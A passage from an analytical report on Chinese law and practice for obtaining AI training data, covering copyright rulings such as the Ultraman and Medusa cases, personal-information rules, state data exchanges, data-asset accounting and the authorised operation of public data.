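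If training does involve reproduction, the developer needs an exception. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists twelve permitted uses, plus any others provided by laws or administrative regulations. Training a commercial model is not among them. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) notes that the law has no exception for text and data mining, meaning computer analysis of works in bulk. European law has one, and American judges can apply an open-ended fair-use test. A Chinese judge who wants to permit training has to interpret the listed uses broadly.

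### Ultraman and Medusa

The best-known Chinese judgments on training each concern a single fictional character. In a Hangzhou case, the defendant ran a platform where users could generate images and train their own models. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and trained LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an existing image model a new subject or style. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) dates the first judgment to September 2024 and the appeal to that December. The appeal court found the platform liable for contributory infringement because it should have known what its users were training and did too little about it.

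Lawyers disagree about what the case means for developers. According to 叶 and colleagues, the trial court reasoned that developers use works in training to learn patterns from them, usually keep them only temporarily and do not show them to the public. The court held that this could be fair use unless evidence showed that the developer wanted the work's original expression, interfered with its normal use or unreasonably harmed its owner. The judges also favoured a "relatively lenient" standard for training, to help the technology develop.

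Ran and colleagues read the judgment much more narrowly. They say the court mentioned fair use only when it refused to order the platform to delete all its Ultraman material, and that nobody had presented evidence that the platform trained its own base model on Ultraman. Their caution seems right because, even if the court's remarks were as broad as 叶 and colleagues report, the case was not about a lab's pre-training, so another court could easily decline to follow them.

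In November 2025 the Jinshan District Court in Shanghai considered a later case, against a user who had trained a model that reproduced Medusa, a character from a popular fantasy series. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that the court held the user directly liable and cleared the platform, which had a complaints procedure and copyright terms in its user agreement. 叶 and colleagues report that the court found the defendant had reproduced the character's original expression for commercial purposes when extracting the material and when training and releasing the model.

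The two decisions may be compatible, although 叶 and colleagues present them as opposites. The Hangzhou court left room to punish a trainer who wants a work's original expression, as someone who trains an add-on to draw Medusa does. A lab that pre-trains on trillions of tokens is in a different position because it would hardly notice if one novel were missing. Its position would be closer to the Medusa defendant's if it later fine-tuned the model on one studio's films so that users could generate similar ones.

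An amended judicial interpretation on copyright, in force since 1 September 2026, apparently does not address model training. LexisNexis' *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes* (2026) lists changes to the test for making a work public, to fair use and to the reprinting of articles. The fair-use change it describes in detail concerns artworks in public places. Someone who photographs a statue may use the photograph reasonably, but may not display it publicly in the same way as the original.

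### What the Supreme People's Court left open

Six days later the court issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, its 24-article opinions on AI disputes. As Zhao points out in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, they are a judicial policy document, so they rank below a judicial interpretation. They create no new law, but judges will probably follow them.

The opinions contain no rule on whether a developer may train on copyrighted works without permission, a question the drafters considered but could not agree on. *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026) summarises the arguments from the court's commentary. Supporters of an exemption compared training to human learning and said that it does not usually reproduce the works or affect their normal use. They also argued that rights holders are so numerous and scattered that asking each of them would be prohibitively expensive. Opponents replied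 that models sometimes do reproduce works or generate competing ones, that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that the existing fair-use provisions do not allow an exemption.

The last objection is the hardest to answer in court, because high transaction costs are a good reason for the legislature to add an exception, but Article 24 does not contain one. The concern about reproduction is easier to address, because courts can punish an infringing output without banning the training behind it. 姜 (2026) reports in *技术不是“免责牌”* that the court plans to guide judges with reference cases and answers to their questions until it is ready to set a rule. The first clear answer on training may therefore come from a single dispute that the court chooses to publicise.

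The court did settle two points that affect a developer's risk. First, liability in AI cases now requires fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Ran and colleagues read an earlier Ultraman judgment from Guangzhou as holding an AI service liable for infringing images without first examining fault. Second, under the opinions, judges in copyright cases should weigh factors such as the source of the training data, each party's role, the precautions taken and who profited.

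A rights holder who sues a developer must first show that the model generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the protected work. If the developer denies infringement, Article 12 directs the court to order the developer to produce the sources of its training data, records of the training process, an account of how the model operates and, where relevant, the scientific theory behind it. Li Jian, who heads the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division, explained in China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence themselves.

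Good records could clear a developer of copying a story by showing that it was never in the training data. That is difficult to prove for famous works, because copies, reviews and fan art appear throughout web crawls. Missing records could also count against a developer. Feng and colleagues describe an unfair competition case over a model that turns people into comic characters, in which the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled against a company that could not prove its model and training data came from its own research.

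The duty arises only after a claimant presents a suspiciously similar output, so a lab can reduce its exposure by preventing its model from reproducing its training data. If a case reaches this stage, the court may see the composition of a corpus that the lab has never published, and the records could show copying that the claimant did not know about.

### Public personal information

Web pages often contain personal information such as names, careers, opinions and photographs. China's Personal Information Protection Law already allowed firms to process information that people had made public, within a reasonable scope and without asking each of them. Article 6 of the September opinions applies this rule to training. Courts should generally find no infringement if the person published the information or someone else lawfully did, the developer stays within a reasonable scope, and the person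 has not expressly refused. The developer still needs consent if the processing has a major effect on the person's rights.

To decide what is reasonable, judges are to consider whether the model needs the information for its purpose, how sensitive the information is, how its use might affect the person, and what uses the person could have expected when publishing it. Using a professor's list of publications would presumably be reasonable, but using a ten-year-old post about a divorce, still public because its author forgot about it, is harder to defend, especially if the model can connect the post to a name.

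Article 6 does not specify how someone should refuse. People can hardly object to a lab if they don't know it has copied their page, and a developer who downloads an old copy of a profile from a public archive will not see a notice added later. If courts require an objection addressed to the developer, very few people will have made one before training ends. If courts accept a general notice on a website, labs will need software to find these notices across billions of pages.

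Faces and voices are more difficult, because the law treats biometric information as sensitive and normally requires separate consent for it. In *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, 游 (2026), an intellectual property lawyer, describes two readings of the law. Under the strict reading, any use of a person's face or voice in training needs that consent. Under the looser one, an ordinary holiday photograph is not sensitive until someone uses it to identify or degrade the person in it. 游 thinks the Supreme People's Court prefers the looser reading but could not say so openly because of the statute. He also doubts that developers can keep ordinary use separate from sensitive use, since a model trained on public photographs may easily learn to match faces with names, and filtering its outputs does not remove that ability.

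The rule for cloned voices is clearer. Under Article 4, a person can sue if someone uses recordings of their voice as training data without consent and imitates it closely enough for listeners to recognise the speaker. Training a speech recogniser on the same recordings would not meet these conditions, though it might still require separate consent.

### Scraping a video platform

Suppose a lab copies three million public clips from a video platform, with their captions, comments and uploaders' names, to pre-train a model that handles text, images and sound. A second company copies the same clips and shows them in its own app.

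The second company is in the same position as the losing party in Guiding Case 262, and it makes little difference that the clips were public. Viewers who watch the clips in its app have less reason to open the original, so the platform can show that it lost traffic and advertising, and that the company built a competing app from the platform's collection.

The lab's case depends more on how it got the clips. If it created thousands of fake accounts to get past the platform's limits, it used improper means under Article 13. The platform would still have to prove harm to its business and to competition. The lab would argue that nobody can watch the platform's clips inside a trained model. The platform could reply that it bore the server costs and, if it licenses video for training, lost a sale. It would have a stronger argument if the lab used the model to launch a short-video generator for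 the same audience. The lab has the better argument on the substitution test while it only trains a general-purpose model, but the outcome under the new clause's wording is hard to predict.

For copyright, the main claimants are the people and studios who made the clips, since a platform usually has only a licence. The second company infringes in the ordinary way by showing their works to the public. The lab doesn't show the works to anyone, but it has stored three million copies and has no listed exception or ruling on pre-training to rely on. A claimant who gets the finished model to produce a near-copy of a clip can then ask for the lab's training records. 叶 and colleagues report that in April 2026 the actors' committee of a national Chinese broadcasting association demanded that anyone collecting performers' images or voices first get written permission.

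The personal information differs from clip to clip. Captions and public comments are probably within Article 6 if the lab needs them to teach the model language and the people who wrote them have not refused. The lab could strengthen its position by removing uploaders' names, which add little to the model's abilities. Faces and voices are harder to remove because they are much of what the lab wants the model to learn from. 游 suggests that a court may find scraping reasonable if the platform's user agreement told people that their posts would be used for training, but he doubts that such blanket consent covers sensitive information. The second company would find it harder to call its use reasonable because it shows people's names and faces to a new audience without asking them.

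The lab could lower its risk by collecting only what the platform lets crawlers access, recording each clip's source, excluding accounts whose owners object, and testing the model for near-copies of its training data before release. It would then have a decent defence against the platform and a reasonable one on most personal information, but its copyright position would still depend on a rule that nobody has written.

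### Who gains from unsettled law

For now the uncertainty mostly helps developers. Neither the Ultraman nor the Medusa judgment penalises a lab for pre-training on public works, and officials have hinted that they want this to continue. Du Changhui, a vice-president of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, said in 2025 that courts should make it easier to obtain and use data at the pre-training stage and protect rights more strictly once a model generates and spreads content. Awards are also small compared with the cost of a frontier model. The earlier Ultraman case ended in an award of RMB 10,000 (about $1,500), and a thousand such awards would total about $1.5 million.

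A lab might fear losing its model more than paying damages. On 26 November 2026 the NDA published a draft policy, *关于完善数据规则 赋能人工智能创新发展的若干意见*, that would let a developer keep its rights in a model if it finds after building it that some of the data was not compliant. The developer would first have to bear any liability the law imposes, and the rule would not apply where a law forbids it. Comments are open until 6 December. Even if the NDA adopts the draft unchanged, the policy cannot override the Copyright Law, and it permits training only where this does not infringe other people's rights.

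The protection is therefore temporary. A lab that trains a model now may have to defend it years later, after a reference case or a new regulation has changed the rules. Data litigation is also growing, with Chinese courts concluding 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, 25.6% more than the year before, according to *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026).

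Researchers close to the industry would prefer a clear exemption over the current tolerance. 赛迪研究院's *AI领域数据合理使用的司法实践与产业启示* (2026) calls the unclear limits of fair use a bottleneck for AI companies that want to comply. 林 (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, proposes an intellectual property exemption as part of an approach that regulates model inputs leniently and outputs strictly. 游 expects developers to go on keeping their training data secret if there is no exemption. Secrecy protects them because potential claimants have no list of sources to search, and a lab has to explain its sources only if its outputs reveal them.

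The uncertainty also affects some labs more than others. A company that runs a large video or social platform can ask its users for permission to train on what they post, and it can use the data clause to stop competitors from collecting those posts. An independent lab has no users' posts of its own, so it must either scrape them against the platform's wishes or do without. The NDA's draft encourages a third option, which is to obtain data in exchange for money, other data or access to models.

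## Buying data through a state exchange

A lab that wants to buy data rather than scrape it can negotiate directly with the owner or use a data exchange, a marketplace that operates with a local government's approval. The first opened in 2015 in Guiyang, in south-western China. By early 2025 there were more than 60, according to *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构*, a 2026 study by Hou and Shi, legal scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. These exchanges are less like stock exchanges than their name suggests. Shenzhen, for example, bars its exchange from running auctions or using market makers, so one seller and one buyer negotiate a contract for each sale.

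### A purchase in Shenzhen

Shenzhen set out the procedure in *深圳市数据交易管理暂行办法* (2023), interim measures whose three-year term ended in early 2026. *数据交易服务规范* (2024), a voluntary city standard in force since December 2024, adds detail. The Shenzhen Data Exchange drafted it with Tencent, two banks and other companies, so the standard is probably a fair guide to how the exchange works now.

Suppose a lab wants to buy two million repair reports from a lift-servicing company to teach its model how technicians diagnose faults. The company may sell on the exchange only if it becomes a data merchant (a firm that the exchange has accredited to sell or broker data) or finds a merchant to sponsor it. A sponsor checks where the data came from, what the company is allowed to do with it and how well the company protects it. The requirements for the lab are lighter, but it has to state its industry, what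 data it needs and why. Under the standard, it also describes its business background, its goals and exactly how it will use the data, which means telling a third party a lot about an unreleased model.

To list the reports, the lift company submits a description, the permitted uses, the update frequency, the pricing method and a sample. The measures also required a compliance report from an outside firm, which the later standard only recommends. The report covers whether the seller is in good standing, whether it obtained the data lawfully and whether any law restricts the sale. Personal information requires an impact assessment, and important data requires a security risk assessment. The exchange may not list data that by itself identifies a particular person, so the company would have to remove the names of technicians and building managers. A registration certificate should shorten the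 check on rights.

The seller usually proposes a price, and either side can hire an appraiser. The standard suggests weighing the data's production cost, quality and value to the buyer. Meanwhile, the lab can try the sample in a test environment provided by the exchange.

The two sides then agree on the purpose, the period of use, how long the lab may keep the data, quality, delivery, price, security duties and confidentiality. The exchange reviews the contract and stores a copy. The retention clause needs the most care when the data is for training. Under the standard, a buyer has to destroy, delete or anonymise the data once the deal ends. The lab can easily delete the files, but the standard does not cover a model already trained on them. The lab should therefore insist on a term that lets it keep, update and release the model after the files are gone.

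The lab pays only after checking that the delivered data performs as the contract specifies. A bank or payment company transfers the money, in one sum or in stages. The exchange issues proof of the transaction and keeps a log for at least 30 years. Fees vary by city. Hou and Shi report that Beijing's exchange lets firms join free for now but charges for transaction support, matching advice and delivery.

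### What the lab receives

How the data arrives largely decides whether the lab can train on it.

| Delivery method | What the lab receives | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| File copy | The dataset itself | Any stage, within the contract |
| Interface call | Masked records in answer to each request | Possible if the lab may store the answers |
| Message queue | A stream of new masked records | Possible on the same condition; suits data that changes constantly |
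| Privacy computing | The result of a computation, while the data stays hidden | Only if the lab can run its training that way |
| Trusted data space | Access under technical controls on who does what | Depends on the controls |

Shenzhen's standard lists every method in the table except the file copy. The list is open-ended, and a later clause covers masking for "static datasets", so copies are evidently allowed. But the listed methods suit credit checks better than pre-training.

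Several privacy computing techniques could in principle support training. In federated learning, each data holder trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the changes to the model. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor where a program can work on data that the machine's operator cannot read. Either might suit a lab that wants to adapt a small model to lift repairs. Pre-training a frontier model this way would mean moving the model, and enormous computing power, to every company with a useful dataset. Few sellers could host the hardware, and most labs would not want to send them an unreleased model.

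These techniques are more promising for inspecting data before buying it. A lab could run its duplicate checker or quality filter over all two million reports inside a sealed environment, take away only the scores, and then decide whether to buy a copy.

### Exchanges, platform companies and merchants

On 7 February 2026 the National Data Administration (NDA), the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the securities regulator issued opinions on developing the firms that help data to circulate. GMT8 Press' *For the first time in our country, we have clarified the cultivation* (2026) lists three kinds of firm: data exchanges, data circulation platform companies and data merchants. The NDA wanted to clarify the role of each, according to its *National Data Work Conference Calls for Accelerated Cultivation of Three Types* (2026), an account of a conference held a few weeks earlier.

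An exchange provides an official venue and rules for trading. A platform company also runs a system where buyers and sellers meet and, like an exchange, can handle delivery and settlement. JD, the e-commerce group, seems to be moving into this business with a platform for exchanging robot training data. A merchant collects and processes data for sale, or markets someone else's.

Hou and Shi find that exchanges now compete with the merchants whose products they list, although the Data Twenty called for exchanges to stay out of the merchants' business. A merchant may well hesitate to show its best dataset and reveal its customers to a rival that also checks its paperwork. Hou and Shi propose explicit duties for exchanges, including treating everyone who trades there equally and letting merchants sell elsewhere on other terms.

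*我国数据流通服务体系研究* (Liu, Wei and Liu, 2026) agrees that a mature market needs the separation but recommends that existing exchanges keep doing both jobs for now. Two of the three authors work for the Shanghai and Jiangsu exchanges, which would keep the business under this proposal. The argument is still partly persuasive, because an exchange that only matches buyers with sellers has little to do where hardly anyone has prepared data for sale. The February opinions also limit the number of exchanges and provide for mergers, which should help a lab that now has to search dozens of catalogues.

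### Paying with a model

*China to boost AI-focused data trading* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the opinions encourage firms to trade data for services, orders, models or application scenarios. The opinions also promote high-quality datasets for AI and support data firms that help AI developers gather and manage data and train models on it.

In the lift example, instead of paying cash, the lab might give the company a model that suggests the likely fault when a technician describes the symptoms. In a trade for orders, a parts supplier might share its test data with a manufacturer in return for a purchase commitment. An application scenario is a real setting for testing and deploying a product, so the lab might get the repair reports and the chance to try its model on 500 working lifts. The opinions also suggest that a firm could contribute data as capital, which would make the lift company a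 shareholder in whatever the lab builds.

Barter of this kind suits AI unusually well. The lift company doesn't know what its reports are worth to a lab, but it can measure whether a diagnostic model saves it call-outs. The lab can supply another copy of a model cheaply, and a multi-year arrangement also brings it new reports. But the lab may use what it learned from the lift company's data to serve a competitor, unless the contract forbids it.

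Such deals are hard to count. A draft of Xinjiang's data trading rules, which cites the February opinions, defines a data trade as an exchange of data for money or another equivalent. Someone therefore has to assign the model a monetary value before the deal can be included in a total, and the parties may have reasons to choose a high one.

### How much trade goes through the exchanges

The figures for exchange trading come mostly from scattered local announcements. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, who collected them, warn that some conflict and that many do not separate annual from cumulative totals. They found 2023 figures for the four best-known exchanges:

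| Exchange | Trade in 2023 (RMB billion) | Later cumulative total (RMB billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 5.0 | None given |
| Guiyang | 2.0 | 5.0 by August 2024 |
| Beijing | 2.0 | 4.5 by June 2024 |
| Shanghai | 1.1 | 2.5 by June 2024 |
| Total | 10.1 | |

The same staff cite estimates that the whole Chinese data market exceeds RMB 200 billion a year (about $30 billion). The RMB 10.1 billion that the four exchanges reported for 2023 is about 5% of that. Yet the staff also report that the share of transactions made through exchanges, or registered with them, grew from under 5% in 2021 to around 20% in 2024. Twenty percent of RMB 200 billion would be RMB 40 billion, about four times the four exchanges' 2023 total.

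Growth between 2023 and 2024 can explain only part of the gap. Guiyang's cumulative total was RMB 5 billion by August 2024. Subtracting the RMB 2 billion from 2023 leaves at most RMB 3 billion for the first eight months of 2024, or RMB 4.5 billion at an annual rate. Any sales before 2023 would lower that figure. The same calculation gives at most RMB 5 billion for Beijing and RMB 2.8 billion for Shanghai. Together the three would have reached at most RMB 12.3 billion, about 2.4 times their 2023 total. If Shenzhen had grown as fast, the four would have reached about RMB 24 billion. The twelve smaller exchanges on the Commission's list add about RMB 20 billion, but that total covers all the years since they opened.

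Registration probably accounts for more of the gap. Two companies can agree a sale privately and then record it with an exchange, and the sale counts towards the 20% even though the exchange did not arrange it. The Commission's staff could not tell whether the exchanges' own totals include such deals. The February opinions may make this practice more common. A December 2025 draft, as summarised on the investment site Webull, would have had exchanges set up procedures for filing contracts and would have encouraged firms to disclose prices. Filing makes private trades more visible, but they still take place outside the exchange.

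The 20% may also be a share of deals rather than of money. If exchanges handled 20% of deals but 5% of the value, their average deal would be about a fifth the size of one made elsewhere. That is plausible, because companies with large, sensitive contracts have the most reason to negotiate privately. Or the 20% may refer to a more narrowly defined market. RMB 10 billion would be 20% of a market worth RMB 50 billion. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but exchanges' own sales were probably well under a fifth of the market by value.

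Even an exact turnover figure would overstate how much data was sold. Shenzhen's interim measures let the exchange trade services and tools as well as data, so a contract for data-cleaning software would count towards turnover. The data products include reports, charts and indices, which are of little use for training a model.

Even fewer figures are available for 2025 and 2026. The journalist Liu Yuanyuan (2026) reports in *“数据要素×”三年行动计划取得积极成效* that, according to an NDA spokesperson, the value of trade in companies' data products and services grew by 39.8% in 2025 and the number of products by 29.29%, so the value per product rose by only about 8%. Liu gives no total in yuan and no separate figure for exchanges. At the end of 2025 the NDA's director counted at least 4,000 connected exchanges, infrastructure operators and merchants, with more than 13,000 products and services between them,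 or about three each. The Zhengzhou exchange is one of the few with a total through the end of 2025, RMB 4.2 billion since it opened in 2022.

### Why buyers and sellers go elsewhere

Most data in China still moves through direct agreements, partly because the exchanges' catalogues are poor. The Commission's staff found that listings are often low in quality and duplicate each other. Buyers who find nothing unusual don't come back, and sellers then have less reason to list anything good. Hou and Shi cite research showing that many exchanges announced a first deal and were hardly heard from again.

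Some subsidies paid for listings whether or not anyone needed the data. Under its 2023 rules on support for the data market, Shanghai's Pudong district offered its exchange up to RMB 100,000 for each local company that listed a data product for the first time. But the district also subsidised trade in products it judged to be of good quality.

Companies with the best data often prefer to keep it to themselves. The Commission's staff find that large technology firms have been wary of state-run services since the crackdown that began in 2020. Hou and Shi say that big internet companies gather data on their own platforms, tidy it a little and sell it as their own, or keep it in-house and sell services based on it, which earns more. Frontier labs have a harder time than most buyers because several companies with huge stores of Chinese text and video, including Alibaba and Tencent, also develop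 models and would be supplying a competitor.

A buyer also cannot judge data without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. Hou and Shi refer to this paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A sample can mislead the buyer. Suppose the lift company's two million reports are really one million reports, each included twice, so that half the dataset is worthless. A random 1% sample would have 20,000 reports but only about 100 matching pairs. Unless the lab knows how to estimate the overall duplication rate from those pairs, the dataset will seem to have almost no duplicates. The lab would learn much more from a trial training run, but that needs a large share of the data. Shenzhen's rule that the buyer may check the data before paying protects the lab better, but it moves the risk to the seller, who has already handed over the data.

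Exchanges also add costs. Each listing needs documents and often a lawyer's report, which Hou and Shi think reduces already small gains from trade. Two firms that meet on an exchange can avoid its fees by signing their next contract privately. Sellers also remain unsure of the rules. Shenzhen's market regulator (深圳市场监督管理局) said it wrote a compliance assessment standard partly because firms lacked clear criteria and independent assessors. It hoped firms would then "dare to enter" the market.

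### What an exchange can add

Exchanges try to fix some of these weaknesses. They connect sellers with firms that clean, package, store and value data, and with lawyers who can say whether a sale is legal. In May 2024, 24 exchanges agreed to align how they name products, conduct sales and protect data. The Shanghai exchange has published instructions for trading important data, which cover security assessments, each side's responsibilities and the consent required from regulators. In July 2025, the NDA and the national market regulator issued a model contract for data intermediation that firms may use or adapt.

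For a lab, the exchange's compliance file may be more useful than its matching of buyers with sellers. If a court orders a developer to show where its training data came from, a dated contract with a report on the source is good evidence, though its strength depends on who did the checking. Hou and Shi report that the Shanghai exchange reviews only the form of an application and leaves the substance to outside firms, which the seller may have hired.

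Large labs have their own lawyers and data engineers and can approach a publisher or manufacturer directly. An exchange should help most when a small developer wants data from a small company and neither has traded data before.

There is little sign so far that frontier labs buy training data this way. The Commission's staff name no AI developer that bought a corpus on an exchange. They report that government agencies and state-owned enterprises accounted for most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange as of 2023. A lab might have bought data without public notice, since exchanges publish few details of individual sales and labs rarely disclose their sources. But exchanges like to advertise successful deals, so they would probably have publicized a sale to a well-known model developer.

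### Data on the balance sheet

Chinese companies can benefit from their data without selling it, because Ministry of Finance rules have allowed them to record data as an asset since January 2024. Data that a company intends to use or license counts as an intangible asset, like a patent, and data it intends to sell counts as inventory. Under international and American accounting standards, a company that produces data for itself must expense the cost immediately.

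Suppose the lift company spends RMB 10 million turning its reports into a dataset that it expects to use for five years. If it records the whole cost as an expense, its profit falls by RMB 10 million that year. If it records an asset and writes off a fifth each year, its profit falls by only RMB 2 million that year, although its cash and reports are the same in both cases. Recording the asset also lowers the company's ratio of debt to assets. If it has debts of RMB 60 million and other assets of RMB 100 million, the ratio falls from 60% to about 56% after the first year's write-off, ignoring tax.

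The Commission's staff think companies are recording data as assets partly to make their finances look stronger. By December 2025, 136 companies listed on China's stock markets had recorded RMB 3.8 billion of data assets, an average of about RMB 28 million each. Another 417 unlisted companies had done the same by March 2026. Local governments owned more than 300 of them, and many of those governments are under pressure to reduce debt.

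Recording data as an asset can also help a company borrow. Tongguan Technology, a payments firm, listed an index of merchants' takings on the Shenzhen exchange and recorded its data as an asset. It then got an unsecured loan of RMB 6 million from a branch of Minsheng Bank, according to Wu Chaoyang and Chang Rui, the lawyers who reviewed the product for listing. The index helps customers analyse how much shops in an area earn and when. It may interest a lender or a retail chain, but it would be of little use for training a language model.

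Financiers then issued asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from the income of a pool of assets. By May 2026, securities linked to data had reached a cumulative RMB 20 billion, more than five times the value of all the data on listed companies' balance sheets. The figure for the whole of 2025 was RMB 5 billion. Investors in most of these securities expected repayment from sources other than data. The first security to rely on data income alone was issued in May 2026. It raised RMB 532 million, less than 3% of the total, and still had a guarantee from a state-owned financial company.

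In June 2026 the authorities stopped approving new securities of this type. They were concerned about weak checks on the underlying assets and about local government financing vehicles. These companies borrow on a local government's behalf, and many were using data to get around limits on their debt. People in the industry said the data was unlikely to bring in much money and the deals depended on guarantees or unrelated income. The halt did not change the accounting rules, so companies can still record data as an asset.

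### Training data or paper assets?

Under the accounting rules, a company initially values a dataset at what it cost to produce, regardless of how useful it is. A badly labelled collection that took a year to build can therefore have a higher book value than a set of expert answers that took a month. Listed companies recorded most of their data assets as intangibles, which suggests that they plan to use or license the data rather than sell it.

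The rules may still help training indirectly. To record a dataset on its balance sheet, a company has to find out what data it holds, what the data cost and what it is for, which many companies have never done. A lab looking for repair reports will find them easier to get from a company that has already catalogued and cleaned them. Some recorded data may well be useful for AI already, since one of the larger entries belongs to iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. But iFlytek had that data before valuing it, and recording it doesn't give other developers access.

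So far, the evidence suggests that recorded data is mainly a paper asset. Companies have used it to raise money through loans and securities, but hardly any of that money depended on someone paying to use the data. A rise in licence income from AI developers, or a lab naming an exchange as the source of a dataset, would be better evidence that developers are buying data this way. Until then, a lab that needs industrial records will probably get further by offering their owner a useful model than by searching an exchange's catalogue.

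## Obtaining government and industrial data

The Chinese state controls much of the data that a lab can neither scrape nor easily buy. Officials define public data as anything that Party and government bodies, public institutions or enterprises produce while carrying out legal duties or providing public services. Examples include hospital files, land records and readings from a city's water meters. In *关于加快公共数据资源开发利用的意见* (2024), the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council set out three ways to use this data. Agencies can publish it on open portals, share it with one another, or authorise a company to turn it into products for sale. The NDA has also been pressing agencies and companies to prepare datasets for AI.

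### Open portals and sharing between agencies

Suppose a lab wants to train a medical model on ten million discharge summaries from a city's public hospitals, the notes doctors write when a patient goes home. It might look first on the city's open data portal, which anyone can download from. The two offices told agencies to prioritize data closely tied to daily life or in strong demand, and to make it accurate, current and machine-readable. But agencies must also protect personal information, trade secrets and national security, so the lab is very unlikely to find discharge summaries there. Portals tend to offer tables, such as bus routes and air-quality readings, which add little to a language model's training.

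Sharing inside government mainly helps officials. One agency can use another's records, so someone opening a restaurant does not have to take the same certificate to several counters. A lab may benefit as a contractor, because the two offices support the training of large models for government services. If the city's health bureau hired the lab to build such a model, the bureau might let it train on the summaries, but the lab should not expect to reuse them in its commercial model.

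### How a city chooses an operator

For commercial use, the lab will probably need to go through authorised operation. The NDA set the national terms in *公共数据资源授权运营实施规范（试行）*, trial rules in force since March 2025. A ministry or a local government at county level or above draws up a plan that covers the data, the likely demand and the intended products. Once its leaders approve the plan, the body in charge chooses an operator by tender, negotiation or another competitive method. Candidates need technical and managerial ability, sound finances, good credit and adequate security. The agreement normally lasts no more than five years. An agency needs consent from any other agency that supplied some of the data before including that data.

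Nanjing's *南京市公共数据授权运营实施细则（试行）* (2024) requires candidates to submit an operating plan, a security pledge and an assessment of their own risks. Experts examine the plan, and the agencies that supply the data, the cyberspace office and the police review the candidate. If the city government agrees with the result, the data bureau posts the winner's name for five working days and then signs the agreement.

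The winner may be close to the government. The two offices allow public institutions that already run data operations to become companies, which the state then manages as its own assets. Changzhi, in Shanxi province, plans a "one bureau, one centre, one company" system in its draft rules, *长治市公共数据资源授权运营实施细则（试行）*. A single company with a city's hospital records would have considerable power over anyone who needs them. *公共数据资源授权运营的模式选择、权益平衡与风险治理* (陈, 周 and 董, 2026) lists the tension between broad access and monopoly among the unsolved problems of authorised operation.

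The NDA tries to limit this power by requiring operators to publish their product lists and serve the market fairly. Operators may not take part, directly or indirectly, in further development of products they have delivered. It therefore seems that a lab could not become the operator, package the summaries as a product and then train its own model on them.

A lab cannot easily make a private arrangement with a willing agency either. Beijing's draft *北京市公共数据资源授权运营管理办法* would bar agencies from going outside the official procedure to have third parties develop public data products for sale, unless another law allows it.

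### What an operator may charge

Operators must supply products for public governance and public-interest work for free. They may charge for commercial products, but the government caps the price. The NDRC and the NDA explain the calculation in *关于建立公共数据资源授权运营价格形成机制的通知* (2025). Officials first work out the most revenue an operator may earn, which is the sum of its reasonable costs, a permitted profit and tax. The permitted profit is a percentage of those costs, equal to the previous year's average yield on ten-year government bonds plus up to six percentage points.

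If the operator spends RMB 20 million (about $3 million) on its commercial products and the bond yield averages 2%, its profit is capped at 8% of that spending, or RMB 1.6 million. Its maximum revenue is therefore RMB 21.6 million before tax. The body that authorised the operator then sets a maximum price for each product, and the operator may charge less. If the operator earns more than its permitted total, officials deduct the excess when they set the limit for the next period, which normally lasts up to three years.

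This should suit a lab, because the price depends on what the records cost to prepare, not on their value to an AI developer. If the discharge summaries were the operator's only commercial product and ten buyers shared the cost equally, each would pay about RMB 2.2 million. The arrangement is less attractive to the operator, which earns the same 8% however useful the records are. But the operator can increase its profit by spending more, unless officials reject the extra costs.

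Operators may charge by product, by period or by the amount of data a customer requests. A bank that looks up one borrower at a time may prefer to pay per request, but the lab would pay RMB 5 million for ten million summaries at half a yuan each.

### Whether the lab gets a copy

Even a lab that can afford the data may not receive it in a form it can train on. The NDA tells authorising bodies to keep raw public data off the market unless an agency has lawfully published it. Changzhi's draft is worded more strictly. It keeps raw data where it is and lets customers use the data but not see it. Chongqing's draft, *重庆市公共数据资源授权运营管理实施办法（试行）*, is more promising because it lets operators offer de-identified datasets as well as interfaces, reports and finished models. A lab might therefore buy the summaries in Chongqing once the operator had removed names and other identifying details, while in Changzhi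 it might have to train inside the operator's system.

The process for obtaining data is another obstacle. A consultation draft of the Nanjing rules would have required operators to apply separately for each use, submit a detailed plan and request no more data than necessary. These requirements hardly work for pre-training, where developers add huge amounts of varied text without knowing which documents will prove useful. A lab fine-tuning a medical model can name a purpose and a type of record, but it would struggle to justify requesting ten million summaries rather than one million. By explaining its request, the lab would also reveal to officials what model it is building and where its own data falls short.

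Cities are starting with uses that mostly need answers rather than a corpus. In *淮南市公共数据资源授权运营实施方案* (2026), Huainan, in Anhui province, puts healthcare and inclusive finance (lending to small firms and others whom banks tend to neglect) first. It plans to add city management and low-carbon projects by the end of 2027.

*公共数据资源登记管理暂行办法* requires agencies to register any data they place under authorised operation and allows them to register other data. By the end of 2025, every province had joined the registration system, which had more than 130,000 entries. Registration should help developers find out what data exists, but a registered dataset may have no buyers, and its operator may offer only an interface.

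### The June 2026 dataset plan

The NDA also wants agencies and companies to build datasets with AI in mind. Its plan for high-quality industry datasets, dated 3 June 2026, covers 19 sectors and five innovation areas, which Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, lists in full. The sectors are:

- scientific research, education, healthcare and meteorology;
- manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, housing construction and natural resources;
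- finance, e-commerce, human resources, and culture and tourism;
- emergency management, public security, urban governance, green and low-carbon development, and social credit.

The innovation areas are embodied intelligence (mainly robots), autonomous driving, biomanufacturing, smart ocean technology and the low-altitude economy, which includes delivery drones and air taxis.

The plan has six actions, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026):

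| Action | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Strengthen foundations and expand capacity | Build more kinds of dataset in more industries and connect them to state data infrastructure |
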